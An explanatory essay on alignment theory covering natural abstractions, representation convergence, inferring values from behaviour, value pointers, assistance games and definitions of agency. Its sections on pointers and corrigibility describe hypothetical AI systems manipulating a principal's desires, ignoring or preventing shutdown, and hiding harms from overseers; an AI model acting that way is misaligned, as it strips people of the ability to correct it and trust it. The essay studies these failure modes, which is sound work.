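| Arrangement | Fluid mechanics only | Population dynamics only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook per subject | 60 pages | 50 pages | 110 pages |
| Everything in one notebook | 90 pages | 90 pages | 90 pages |
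| A separate notebook for differential equations | 60 pages | 50 pages | 90 pages |

The last arrangement is at least as good as the others for every guest. The desk's staff have in effect discovered the concept of a differential equation by trying to carry less paper. Ordinary compression gives no such result, because it minimises only the total length and can produce something unintelligible.

Eisenstat proved that any two nearly optimal arrangements ("condensations") of the same information approximately correspond. Two minds that organise their knowledge well in this sense can therefore translate between their concepts. A natural latent covers only what all the observables have in common, while a condensation also has variables for what some of them share and for details specific to each one.

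Demski points out several limits of the theory. A nearly optimal arrangement doesn't always exist. The theory also ignores limits on computation, which every real mind has. And it depends heavily on the assumption that guests ask several questions at once. If they asked one at a time and storage were unlimited, the best library would just hold a separately compressed answer to each question, with no shared concepts.

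*Research directions in condensation* (2026) describes an artificial case in which the theory works well. Each observation is the sum of rolls from two dice of unknown bias, and each die contributes to many observations. The efficient concepts are the biases of the individual dice. Scenes with detail at many scales are harder, because the variable for a tree's overall shape overlaps with the variables for its branches. In cases like this there may be no one-to-one match between two good sets of concepts, but a few concepts in one set may still determine each concept in the other. A pointer to one of our concepts would then be longer but still usable. If five of a system's concepts together made up one of ours, naming them would take about 85 bits, plus the rule for combining them. *Research directions in condensation* lists examples closer to real minds among the things the theory still needs.

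### Do neural networks converge?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that as neural networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if some networks learn from images and others from text. They tested it by giving pictures to a vision model and the pictures' captions to a language model. Each model turns its input into a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. If the two models represent the world alike, pictures that are close together in the vision model's space should have captions that are close together in the language model's space. They reported that this similarity increased with capability.

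Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores by chance. Wider networks represent each item with more numbers, which makes some measures give a positive score even to unrelated data. Deeper networks can also score higher because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing two 30-layer networks gives 900 chances of a lucky match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that captions no longer went with their pictures, and recalculated the best match many times. They then counted only similarity above a threshold that about 95% of the shuffled scores fell below.

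They applied this to 1,024 captioned pictures and 204 pairings of a language model with a vision model. One common measure, linear CKA, compares the overall pattern of similarities among all the items. Its correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For Procrustes distance, another overall measure, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. But it stayed near 0.85 for a measure of how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on local neighbourhoods and not on the overall layout.

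*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replies that this comparison mixes up two differences. The neighbour measure is local and ignores distances, while the overall measures are global and depend on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, it joins all 1,024 items with the 1,023 links that have the smallest total length, then counts how many links two networks share. After the same correction, all 204 pairings shared more links than chance would explain, and the overlap generally rose with model size.

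They then required the distances to match as well. At a setting where a 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight to about 0.39, the local score fell to 39% of its earlier value and the global score to 35%. At a setting ten times stricter, both fell to less than 6%. The trend with capability also flattened, which is better evidence that distances converge less, because stricter scoring lowers the scores in any case.

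The global measure partly reflects local structure. A network of links with the smallest total length always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of the 1,023 links are of this kind. This may be part of why the local and global scores match so closely across the 204 pairings (rank correlation 0.968). Still, both groups find that more capable networks increasingly agree about which things are alike, but much less about how alike they are.

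This is encouraging for the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it's indirect evidence about alignment targets. The tests concern representations of captioned pictures in general, and none checks whether the networks share a concept of corrigibility or of human values. The networks also learned from text that people wrote and pictures that were mostly taken by people, so they may converge partly because their training data came from similar sources. The language models tested date from about 2023 and are much weaker than current ones.

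### Similar on ordinary cases

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) gives a less hopeful explanation of the same evidence. Sharks and dolphins had very different ancestors but have similar shapes because both had to swim fast. The shape also depends on having a backbone, and octopuses, which hunt in the same sea without one, look nothing like sharks. Minds might likewise converge on a concept because they face similar pressures and have similar designs, and no longer share it when either changes.

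Image classifiers are the main example. They agree with people about ordinary photographs of apples, but a change to the pixels that people barely notice can make a classifier confidently label the apple a toaster. In one experiment, researchers trained classifiers to give consistent answers for the same image at several resolutions. Attacks on these classifiers produced changes that made sense to people. For instance, to turn an elephant into a dinosaur, the attack coloured it green and added spikes. The classifiers could learn the human-like concept from ordinary pictures, but only with the right design.

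One reader replied that nearly every mind is under pressure to predict well and to use little time and memory. If so, minds of most designs should still converge on similar concepts. The toaster example is a problem for this view, because the ordinary classifiers learned from the same kind of pictures. A defender could say that those classifiers only had to get labels right, and that a system with a full model of the world would have fewer ways to go wrong. Tests on ordinary pictures can't settle this, because even the fragile classifiers do well on them.

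### Electrons and "easy to understand"

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guessed that most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky came down to this hypothesis. If human concepts had no short and faithful translation into an AI system's concepts, people could not get the system to follow instructions as they meant them or give it human values. Wentworth wrote that a 99% chance of doom would then seem reasonable. He gave Yudkowsky's view a 10–20% chance of being basically correct.

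Yudkowsky replied that he expects AI systems to share some human concepts for predicting the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in them. He expects less overlap in concepts about what one can do with things, and much less in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand". Easiness isn't a property of the environment, and a system that never experiences effort may have no such category. It might instead sort problems by which of seven methods work on them. Yudkowsky considers both corrigibility and human values heavily reflective.

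It isn't always obvious which concepts are reflective. One reader gave "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as examples of concepts that aren't. Another objected that the boundary of "marriage" also seems to depend on the speaker, since a Catholic priest may say after an annulment that two people were never married, while someone else says they were.

Several readers answered that human minds are part of the AI system's environment, so a system that has to predict people will need to represent what they find easy. It will also need to represent what they value, including values they describe badly. A teacher can better predict students' mistakes if she knows the right answer, and a system might better predict someone's confused remarks about what matters if it represents what they are trying to express.

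This reply gives a good reason to expect a capable system to have the concept "what humans value" somewhere, even if the system's own motives are nothing like it. Wentworth makes a more cautious version of the argument. He thinks "easy for a human to understand" may be a natural concept for predicting humans, but he isn't confident. He wouldn't expect an AI system to use it as people do, by consulting its own sense of effort, so people's intuitions about how they use it would be a poor guide. Designers might still be able to point at the concept.

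The system built on quantum fields is the hard case for this reply, because it can predict people without any concept of a person. Suppose its designers train it to do what an overseer would approve of. While the overseer is in the room, the system can predict the approval from the physics of the overseer's body. When the overseer is absent, "what the overseer would approve of" has to refer to something inside the system's model, and whatever stood in for approval during training may not be what the designers meant. No real computer could simulate the world as quantum fields, and Wentworth uses the case as an extreme illustration, not a forecast. Limited computing power pushes real systems towards summaries, but it doesn't guarantee that those summaries will be the ones people use.

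About a year and a half after the original exchange, Wentworth questioned whether corrigibility is reflective. Yudkowsky's way of finding it is reflective, because he asks an AI system to imagine building another AI while prone to errors, and to consider how it would want that AI to behave. But Wentworth argues that the behaviour this picks out could be an ordinary pattern in the world, which someone might describe without any imagined self-examination. He has a candidate, based on how agents treat goals that serve other goals. His argument seems logically right, since a roundabout description can pick out a simple thing, but it doesn't show that corrigibility is simple, which would take a direct definition that survives testing.

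Yudkowsky also said he thinks more of the disagreement is about whether machine learning can reliably point a system in any chosen direction, even if a short translation exists. Wentworth answered that he doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either, and hopes for other methods, such as redirecting a system's internal search.

### Caring about trees

Wentworth also separates the things that people care about from human values themselves. People care about trees, cars and other people, not about the positions of particles. He thinks these things are at least 85% likely to be natural abstractions. He is less certain about the values, mainly because they can differ so much between cultures. Another commenter similarly contrasted "trees" with "justice". There may be some natural idea of fairness in game theory, but the human concept of justice probably also depends on social instincts with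 a long and accidental evolutionary history.

Given this distinction, Wentworth and the defenders of complex values can both be right. Suppose that human values involve 1,000 natural concepts, each with a weight written in 10 bits. Picking out the concepts takes 17,000 bits and the weights take another 10,000, or about 3.4 kilobytes in total. That is far too long to guess, but tiny compared with the genome's limit of 775 megabytes. If every pair of concepts also interacted in its own way, at 10 bits a pair, the total would rise to about 5 million bits. So even if each concept takes few bits to name, the total length depends on how the concepts combine, and we can infer little about that from the natural abstraction hypothesis.

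Some people now make the stronger claim that goodness itself is a natural abstraction. A participant in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* argues that frontier language models seem to have grasped it somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, rather than merely mirroring human values. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* discusses a similar impression some people had of an earlier model, Claude Opus 3, and leaves open whether its concept of goodness is natural or only matches ours in familiar cases. Sensible answers to ordinary moral questions can't settle this, because we would expect them in either case. A more useful experiment would attack "good" the way "apple" was attacked, by searching hard for whatever a model rates as best and then checking whether people still recognise it as good.

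## Can values be learned from behaviour or pointed at, instead of written down?

Even a system with all our concepts would have to find out what people want. It could watch people and work out what they are trying to achieve, which researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and looks for behaviour with a high total score. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the behaviour. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a successful case in which an AI system used a skilled pilot's helicopter stunts to set the free parameters of a model, then flew the helicopter itself.

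This works for expert pilots because their flights show fairly well what they were aiming for. Most behaviour is harder to interpret. Suppose Dan plans every evening to diet but eats cake whenever someone offers it. Most people would say that he wants to be healthy and has a weakness for cake, but his behaviour also fits the theory that he wants cake and just enjoys making plans.

### Every goal fits every behaviour

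Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a learner can't identify the right explanation of a person's behaviour by preferring simple theories. In their model, a policy π gives the person's action in every situation. A reward function R scores each action in each situation between −1 and 1. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's skill and biases. A planner-reward pair (p, R) explains the behaviour if p(R) = π.

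They assume that the learner already knows the whole policy, including what Dan would do in situations he has never been in, so more observation can't help.

If any planner is possible, any reward function fits any policy, because some planner ignores the reward function and always returns that policy. Dan's behaviour, for example, might come from wanting to be as ill as possible and pursuing that goal very badly. A system that can't rule out any reward function also can't act safely. Its regret is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy, and whatever it does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

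Similar results hold for any learner that makes no assumptions, and the usual remedy is a simplicity prior. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this remedy fails here.

### Short explanations that get Dan wrong

Here are five explanations of everything Dan does. In the first, ṗ and Ṙ are the planner and reward function most people would attribute to him.

| Explanation | What Dan wants | How he chooses | How a system would help him |
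|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible (ṗ, Ṙ) | Health, and some pleasure | Well in the evening, badly near cake | Keep cake out of sight |
| Indifferent (p_π, 0) | Nothing | He follows a fixed script | It has no reason to do anything |
| Greedy (p_g, R_π) | To do exactly what he does | Perfectly | Keep the diet plans and the cake coming |
| Anti-greedy (−p_g, −R_π) | To avoid everything he does | He always picks a worst option | Stop him doing whatever he was about to do |
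| Reversed (−ṗ, −Ṙ) | Bad health, and some displeasure | As in the sensible explanation, but backwards | Make him ill |

The indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy explanations are degenerate, because they only restate the policy. The indifferent planner p_π returns π for every reward function, including the one that is zero everywhere. The greedy explanation uses a reward R_π(s, a) that is 1 if Dan takes action a in situation s, and 0 otherwise. The greedy planner p_g picks the action with the highest immediate reward, so given R_π it always picks the action Dan takes. The anti-greedy explanation uses the negative of a planner, defined by (−p)(R) = p(−R). The two minus signs cancel, so (−p_g)(−R_π) = p_g(R_π) = π.

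All three have very short descriptions given the policy. Let (p, R) be any pair that explains Dan's behaviour. Running p on R produces π, so a program for the pair becomes a program for the policy with one extra instruction:

K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁

A program for π becomes a program for the indifferent pair if we add "ignore the reward" and a reward of zero:

K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(π) + c₂

Together these give K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁ + c₂. This holds for every pair that explains the behaviour, including the shortest, so the indifferent pair is at most a constant longer than the shortest. The same argument works for the greedy pair, which needs a line to compare an action with Dan's and a loop to find the maximum, and for the anti-greedy pair, which also needs two minus signs.

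Armstrong and Mindermann call a language "reasonable" if conversions like these never add more than some small constant c. The proof is then almost immediate, so the main question is whether real languages are reasonable. Ordinary programming languages clearly are, since each conversion takes a line or two of code, but a language built to give the sensible pair a one-bit name would not be.

The reversed explanation works for any pair, since (−ṗ)(−Ṙ) = ṗ(Ṙ) = π. Reversing it again gives back the original, so the two descriptions differ in length by at most c. They could still differ greatly in likelihood, because 20 extra bits would cut the reversed explanation's starting weight by a factor of a million. But the reversal may add fewer bits than that, since a programmer can write "minimise" for "maximise" and a table of harms for a table of benefits at about the same length.

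### What Armstrong and Mindermann leave as a conjecture

They proved that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum length. They only conjecture that the sensible pair is not.

One of Armstrong and Mindermann's arguments is that a sensible account of a person needs exact numbers for their biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. Much of this detail is already in the policy, but Armstrong and Mindermann think that dividing the policy into wants and mistakes takes a lot of extra information, because people divide it differently. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about risky choices, and some changed their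 minds after hearing an argument. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple rule for making this division, without finding one.

These arguments are much weaker than the proof. If there are a million ways to divide behaviour into wants and mistakes, choosing one takes only 20 bits. The shortest program that predicts Dan may also contain something like a desire for health and a weakness for cake, since his brain presumably does. The sensible explanation would then be about as short as the degenerate ones. Even then, a learner would have little reason to prefer the sensible explanation to the reversed one on grounds of simplicity, so the practical problem remains even if the conjecture is false.

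Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help. If we also count running time, the indifferent pair stays near the minimum, because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the length of the reward function doesn't exclude a reward of zero, and limiting the length of the planner doesn't exclude the greedy planner. If we required the planner and the reward function to have similar lengths, a learner could still use the indifferent explanation in some situations and the greedy one in the others.

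### What would let a learner get Dan right?

People constantly infer each other's preferences, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. These "normative assumptions" are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and no observation of behaviour could establish them.

For Dan, we might assume that an action is probably a mistake if the person regrets it afterwards, and probably isn't if they stand by it. Suppose Dan regrets the cake and stands by his plans. This counts against the indifferent and greedy explanations, in which he makes no mistakes. It also counts against the anti-greedy one, in which everything is a mistake, and the reversed one, in which the mistake is the diet. So a one-sentence assumption gives evidence against all four explanations, if the reader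 knows what regret is. But the assumption isn't robust. People regret sensible bets that they happened to lose, and a system that could change someone's mind could make them stand by almost anything.

A more promising assumption is that people are roughly right when they say what others want. Such remarks are also behaviour, so a system that predicts people well will learn how they attribute preferences, and designers would only have to add the assumption. This seems to me the best reply to the theorem, because it moves most of the complexity into something the system has to learn anyway. But attributions vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions, so designers would still have to choose whose attributions to use and under what conditions.

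Looking inside the brain provides evidence that isn't in the policy. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house. Only four tens would beat her, which is unlikely, but Bob is betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and be going by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be going by his confidence. These goals are opposites, yet they lead to the same action. Anyone who could read her reasoning would see whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But the parts of a brain aren't labelled, so the observer would first need to know what each part represents.

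A system could also learn the planner. One method starts with a flexible model of a noisily rational person, who usually chooses better options but sometimes errs at random, and then adjusts it to fit someone with systematic biases. Another trains the model on tasks where the designers know the reward. For example, if Dan plays chess to win, the system could infer from his blunders how far ahead he plans, then look for the same limitation in how he eats. Both methods also need normative assumptions. The first assumes that people are close to rational, and the second assumes that they make the same kinds of mistakes in different parts of life.

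Any assumed planner will be somewhat wrong, and small errors about the planner can lead to large errors about how much someone values the distant future. Suppose Dan is just willing to give up one unit of pleasure today for better health in 30 years. If he discounts the future by 3% a year, that health must be worth about 2.5 units when it arrives. A learner that assumes 5% will infer 4.7 units. For a benefit 100 years away, the same error would make the inferred value eight times too high. Skalse and Abate study the effects of such errors in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

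### Four pointers

A pointer tells a system where to find the target instead of what it contains. Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, compares this to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. Writing a square-root algorithm is much easier than guessing the digits, and nobody would complain that the algorithm only moves the problem up a level. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences, but he doubts that anyone knows such a rule. The analogy also leaves out that we can check a square root by multiplying it by itself but have no comparable test for human values.

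Four well-known pointers leave different things to specify:

| Pointer | Which person? | Which wants? | What idealisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Want what the principal wants" | The principal, at some particular time | Impulses, plans or considered judgements, before or after the system's influence | None, so it includes the principal's mistakes |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Everyone alive, and perhaps future people or animals | Those that people would still share after reflection | More knowledge and better thinking, in some order |
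| Christiano's indirect normativity | One recorded person | Whatever that person finally writes down | An imagined room with its tools and time |
| Assistance games | The human player | Whatever the model of human behaviour implies | Whatever the assumed planner counts as a mistake |

The shortest description that points at values is "want what the principal wants", where the principal is the person whose instructions the system is meant to accept. This short form is dangerous because a system trying to come to share its principal's wants might scan the principal's brain and then kill everyone, so that it could study the scan at leisure without being shut down. "Help the principal get what they want" avoids that failure, but the system might change the principal to want something easier to provide.

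Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system can favour such a change even when it is almost sure that implanted desires don't count. Suppose it gives them a 1% chance of counting. Leaving Dan alone is worth 60 points by his present desires. Giving him a desire that is trivial to satisfy is worth 59.8 points by his present desires and 100 by the new one. The expected value of the change is 0.99 × 59.8 + 0.01 × 100 ≈ 60.2, which is more than 60, so the system makes it. To prevent this, designers would need to define manipulation, which would make the pointer longer.

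Coherent extrapolated volition has the system act where people would agree if they knew more, thought better and were more like the people they wish they were. This handles Dan's cake well, since a wiser Dan would presumably still want to be healthy. Whether the description stays short depends on how much the details of the extrapolation matter. Designers can leave out the order in which people learn facts if it doesn't affect the values they reach. Otherwise, designers have to make a long list of choices to specify what "knew more" means.

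Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, tried in 2012 to make a pointer of this kind mathematically exact. His version of indirect normativity starts with detailed records of one person and defines that person as the simplest program that fits the records. The goal is whatever utility function the person would eventually write down if given a very long time and enormous computing power. The AI system only has to make good guesses about the result of this thought experiment, not run it. The records might contain more bits than the genome, but machines can collect them, so the part that designers write stays short. The weak point is the definition of the person, because a short program might match the records perfectly and still behave differently from the person in the thought experiment.

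In an assistance game, a person and a machine share one reward function, but only the person knows it, so the machine has to learn it from what the person does. This is CHAI's main proposal and the easiest of the four to state mathematically. Its description is short if the designers assume that the human player is noisily rational. A realistic planner would take much longer to describe, for the reasons Dan illustrates.

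A rough estimate suggests that pointers save the most length when human values are most complex. Naming one person out of eight billion takes 33 bits. If the other choices took 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 100,000, the whole pointer would be about 17,000 bits long. The earlier estimate for 1,000 natural concepts with separate weights was 27,000 bits, so a pointer would save little. With interactions between every pair of concepts, the estimate was about 5 million bits, and a pointer would be about 300 times shorter. These figures hold only if the system already has concepts like "person" and "want". They also measure only length, and a short pointer with one wrong choice could still be a disaster.

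### The pointers problem

Wentworth describes a difficulty for all of these proposals in *The Pointers Problem*. Suppose an AI system shows you pictures of two possible worlds for you to rank. In one of them a genocide is taking place in an obscure country, but the pictures don't show it. You would rank the worlds about equally, even though you would much prefer the one without the genocide if you knew about it.

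Your values depend on hidden variables in your own model of the world, such as whether distant people are suffering. You can only rank worlds by your estimate of those variables, so a system that optimises for your rankings optimises for the estimate. It then has no reason to prevent suffering you won't notice, and it may have a reason to hide suffering you would otherwise notice. *The pointers problem distilled* notes that some of these variables, such as another person's inner experience of happiness, are impossible to observe.

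Designers could try to make the system optimise for the variables themselves, but they would have to find those variables in the system's model instead of their own. This may be impossible for some variables, such as the wishes of ghosts, which a more accurate model may not contain. The natural latents theorem gives some hope for others, because it shows when a variable in one mind's model must be a function of a variable in another's. But knowing that a match exists doesn't tell designers where it is. Similarly, Yudkowsky says that programmers can write a function that scores a webcam image, but don't know how to point a modern learning system at the actual paperclips that cause the image.

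A pointer may still be short despite the pointers problem. The difficulty is knowing which of the system's variables represents other people's suffering, and rankings of pictures can't distinguish between two variables that differ only in cases nobody sees.

### Would an uncertain system let people correct it?

Another attraction of assistance games is that a system uncertain about its goal has a reason to let people stop it. In Russell's example, a robot is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its owner. The booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, and the robot treats every value as equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot asks first, she will accept only when the value is positive. That happens 60% of the time, with an average value of 30, so letting her decide is worth 18 on average, more than either alternative.

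The objection from fully updated deference is that this reason to ask disappears as the robot learns. Suppose the robot becomes certain that the booking is worth 25. Asking now gains nothing, and if she wrongly refuses one time in ten, it reduces the expected value to 22.5. The robot should then ignore her. That would be fine if the robot were right, but it would also ignore her if it had become certain of something false.

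It may also resist shutdown long before it is certain. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* imagines a system that considers three theories equally likely: that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and runs for the off switch. The system rules out blue paperclips, so guessing between the other two theories would give it an even chance of getting everything right. Letting people switch it off could easily be better than guessing, because they would then pursue what they really want, which might include a lot of red or yellow things. But the system has a better option: it can prevent the shutdown, find out which theory is right and then fill the universe with, say, red paperclips.

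Russell replied that a system could only become certain of something so bad if its designers had given zero probability to what people want. He added that if the learned goal were only slightly wrong, and people got 99.9% of the best possible value, they would still do far better than they could on their own. He also argued that continuing to observe is itself an action, which the system should let people veto unless it is guaranteed to be harmless. Yudkowsky answered that the system will stop deferring once it expects no further useful evidence, even if it isn't certain, and that it can foresee that point and protect itself in advance. He expects any learning rule people can currently state to end up far from human values.

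So the disagreement is mostly about whether the system could end up with a badly wrong model that no evidence would correct. Armstrong and Mindermann's result makes this easier to imagine than the paperclip story does. The designers could give the right reward function a good prior probability and still get the wrong answer because they assumed the wrong planner. Suppose an assistant assumes that Dan's errors are random. Every party adds to its evidence that he wants cake. His instruction to stop buying cake is only one more noisy observation, so after enough parties the assistant will treat it as a slip.

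This supports Yudkowsky's claim that a system could be confidently wrong, but not his claim about how wrong it would be. People give so much evidence that they don't want to die that even a poor model of their planning should show this. The evidence is thinnest for choices that nobody has ever faced. People also care about much more than their actions can show, so a system has to predict the rest of a person's values from a small sample. De Font-Reaulx calls this the value generalization problem in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*. A system powerful enough to reshape the world would depend heavily on those predictions.

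More research helps a system in an assistance game only if the system interprets the results correctly, and that again depends on the assumed planner. This holds even if, as defenders of assistance games can say, the system would have an enormous incentive to learn more before acting. If it has a billion years ahead of it, a thousand years of research takes only a millionth of its time.

### The cost of agreeing on many objectives

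Even without the problem of biased planners, conveying what people want requires communication. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) proves lower bounds on how much communication is needed. The setting has N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Each objective assigns a score between 0 and 1 to every state of its own task. The agents exchange messages until, with high probability, their expected scores for each objective differ by at most ε. They are honest, perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, but may start with different beliefs. If these agents need a lot of communication to agree, real people and machines should need at least as much.

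Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, every possible method of communication needs at least on the order of

M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits. Roughly, it takes log₂(1/ε) bits to give a number between 0 and 1 to within ε, there are M such numbers, and about N²/2 pairs of agents have to agree on them. In *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi argues that M matters more than N in practice, because AI systems have to agree with us but not necessarily with each other.

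Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that designers should choose a small set of objectives. The formula supports this less strongly than it seems to. Ignoring the constant factor, one person and one AI system need about 130 bits to agree on five objectives to within 0.01. For a million objectives they need about 27 million bits, or 3.3 megabytes, which is less than a typical photograph from a good camera. The number of bits becomes unmanageable only if the number of objectives grows exponentially, for example if every state of the world needs its own objective, since just 100 yes-or-no facts give about 10^30 states.

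The bound also concerns the worst case. Some sets of M objectives require this much communication, but the theorem doesn't show that human values are among them. If a short rule generates the scores for all million objectives, and the agents already share the concepts in the rule, they can communicate the rule instead. So the theorem shows what happens if human values have no short description, but not whether they have one.

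The same question arises for pointers. Coherent extrapolated volition is meant to avoid writing ethics down, but *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways to Alignment* (2025), a talk by Nayebi, gives it as an example of writing down all of human ethics, which the bounds are supposed to rule out. If the agents only need to agree on one overall score for each outcome, then M is 1. Nayebi could fairly answer that people would still disagree about that score in different ways for different outcomes.

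That answer relies on other bounds, which depend on the number of states, D. One of them covers agents that first build a shared set of beliefs and then use it to reach agreement, and whose beliefs change only gradually with each bit they receive. If ν measures how far apart their beliefs were at the start, the cost is at least on the order of

M · N² · (Dν + log(1/ε))

Agreeing on even one objective then takes a lot of resources if D is astronomically large, unless the agents almost agree already. This bound needs more assumptions than the general one, including a particular structure for what each agent knows at the start.

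Nayebi considers methods that agents with limited computing power could use to learn by sampling. If the agents' beliefs differ only about an event with a probability of one in a billion, they may need about a billion samples to find the difference. If the probability shrinks exponentially as the number of states grows, the number of samples needed grows exponentially too. Nayebi infers that some reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what people meant, is inevitable in large state spaces, and recommends testing the most dangerous situations instead of trying to cover them all. This advice is sensible because a system that searches hard for high scores may make a one-in-a-billion case common.

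Nayebi's most dramatic figure is less informative because it applies to one particular method, in which the agents have to be nearly indistinguishable from perfect reasoners. With this method, two agents with limited computing power, one objective and very loose standards of agreement would need more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe. This is an upper bound, so it leaves open whether a better method could be fast.

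## Does agency have a short definition?

Many alignment targets mention agents. "Help the principal get what they want" refers to someone who wants things and acts on those wants, and a rule against manipulation protects people's ability to decide for themselves. A system that can't tell agents from the rest of the world can't follow either instruction.

Some researchers also propose people's agency as a target in its own right. On this view, an AI system wouldn't need to know what people want, as long as it kept them able to get it. Loss of agency is already a practical concern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports the first large-scale evidence that conversations with current AI assistants can disempower users, and suggests that optimising assistants for short-term satisfaction may make this worse.

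### Four one-line definitions

An agent is roughly something that acts to achieve a goal. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, measure how well a system does this in general. A system π takes actions in an environment μ, which sends back observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the system can expect, which by assumption never exceeds 1. The system's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ)

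where the sum covers all computable environments of this kind. The weights 2^−K(μ) are a simplicity prior over environments. The formula doesn't need a list of goals, because each environment's rewards already define one. Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess. A program that merely records which actions paid off after each observation scores higher, and it scores higher still if it also remembers further back and plans ahead.

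This measures competence, and a system can be competent by accident. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two fair coins will land heads. The best strategy is always to guess one, so a rock with "1" painted on it does as well as any player can.

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we should attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us explain it. They compare two kinds of explanation. A "device" explanation lists what the system does in response to each input, while an "agent" explanation names a goal and assumes that the system pursues it fairly well. Let M_d and M_g be the average probabilities that the two kinds of explanation give to the observed behaviour. If both kinds are equally likely at the start, then

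P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

This was tested on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanation by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured the agent explanation by about 940 to one.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock might happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't trying to stop the water. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

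The paper's example is a mouse on ice that chooses left or right but slips the opposite way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%. The experimenters can test why the mouse chooses right by usually putting the cheese on the left and letting the mouse learn this. If it switches to the left, it was choosing right to get the cheese. They can also change the setup so that getting the cheese doesn't depend on where the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in how slippery the ice is, it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

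MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a given goal, they consider policies at every level of competence, each as random as that level allows. They then ask how much better the best of these policies predicts the system's choices than random guessing does. For a single choice between n options,

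MEG(π) = max over β of E[ log π_β(action | situation) − log(1/n) ]

where β is the level of competence and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. Suppose a mouse can see the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model also gives this an 80% chance, and its average log probability is −0.50. Random guessing gets −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

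### A thermostat and a rock

Two cases to consider are a rock falling off a cliff and a thermostat that switches the heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is too warm.

| Definition | Thermostat | Rock |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Low, but perfect in some environments | Low, but perfect in some environments |
| Agents and devices | Close to even | Device |
| Would it adapt? | Not by itself, but yes with its designers | No |
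| MEG | Maximal for keeping the room near the setting | Zero |

The rock is easy to rule out as an agent. Newton's laws explain why it falls along a parabola, but "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. The rock also has no options to choose between, so its MEG is zero.

The thermostat is harder to classify because the rule "heat the room when it's cold" and the goal "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. If both take 30 bits and predict its behaviour perfectly, the probability that it is an agent is 50%. In a language where the goal takes five fewer bits, the probability rises to 97%.

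If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat fails Kenton and colleagues' test. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. By the same reasoning, a rock that a plumber cut to fit a pipe is part of an agent. This answer is useful because it traces the thermostat's purpose to its designers.

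Kenton and colleagues likewise say that in most systems trained by reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent but the finished policy isn't. A modern language model could be an exception, because even with fixed weights it might act differently if told that the heater now cools the room.

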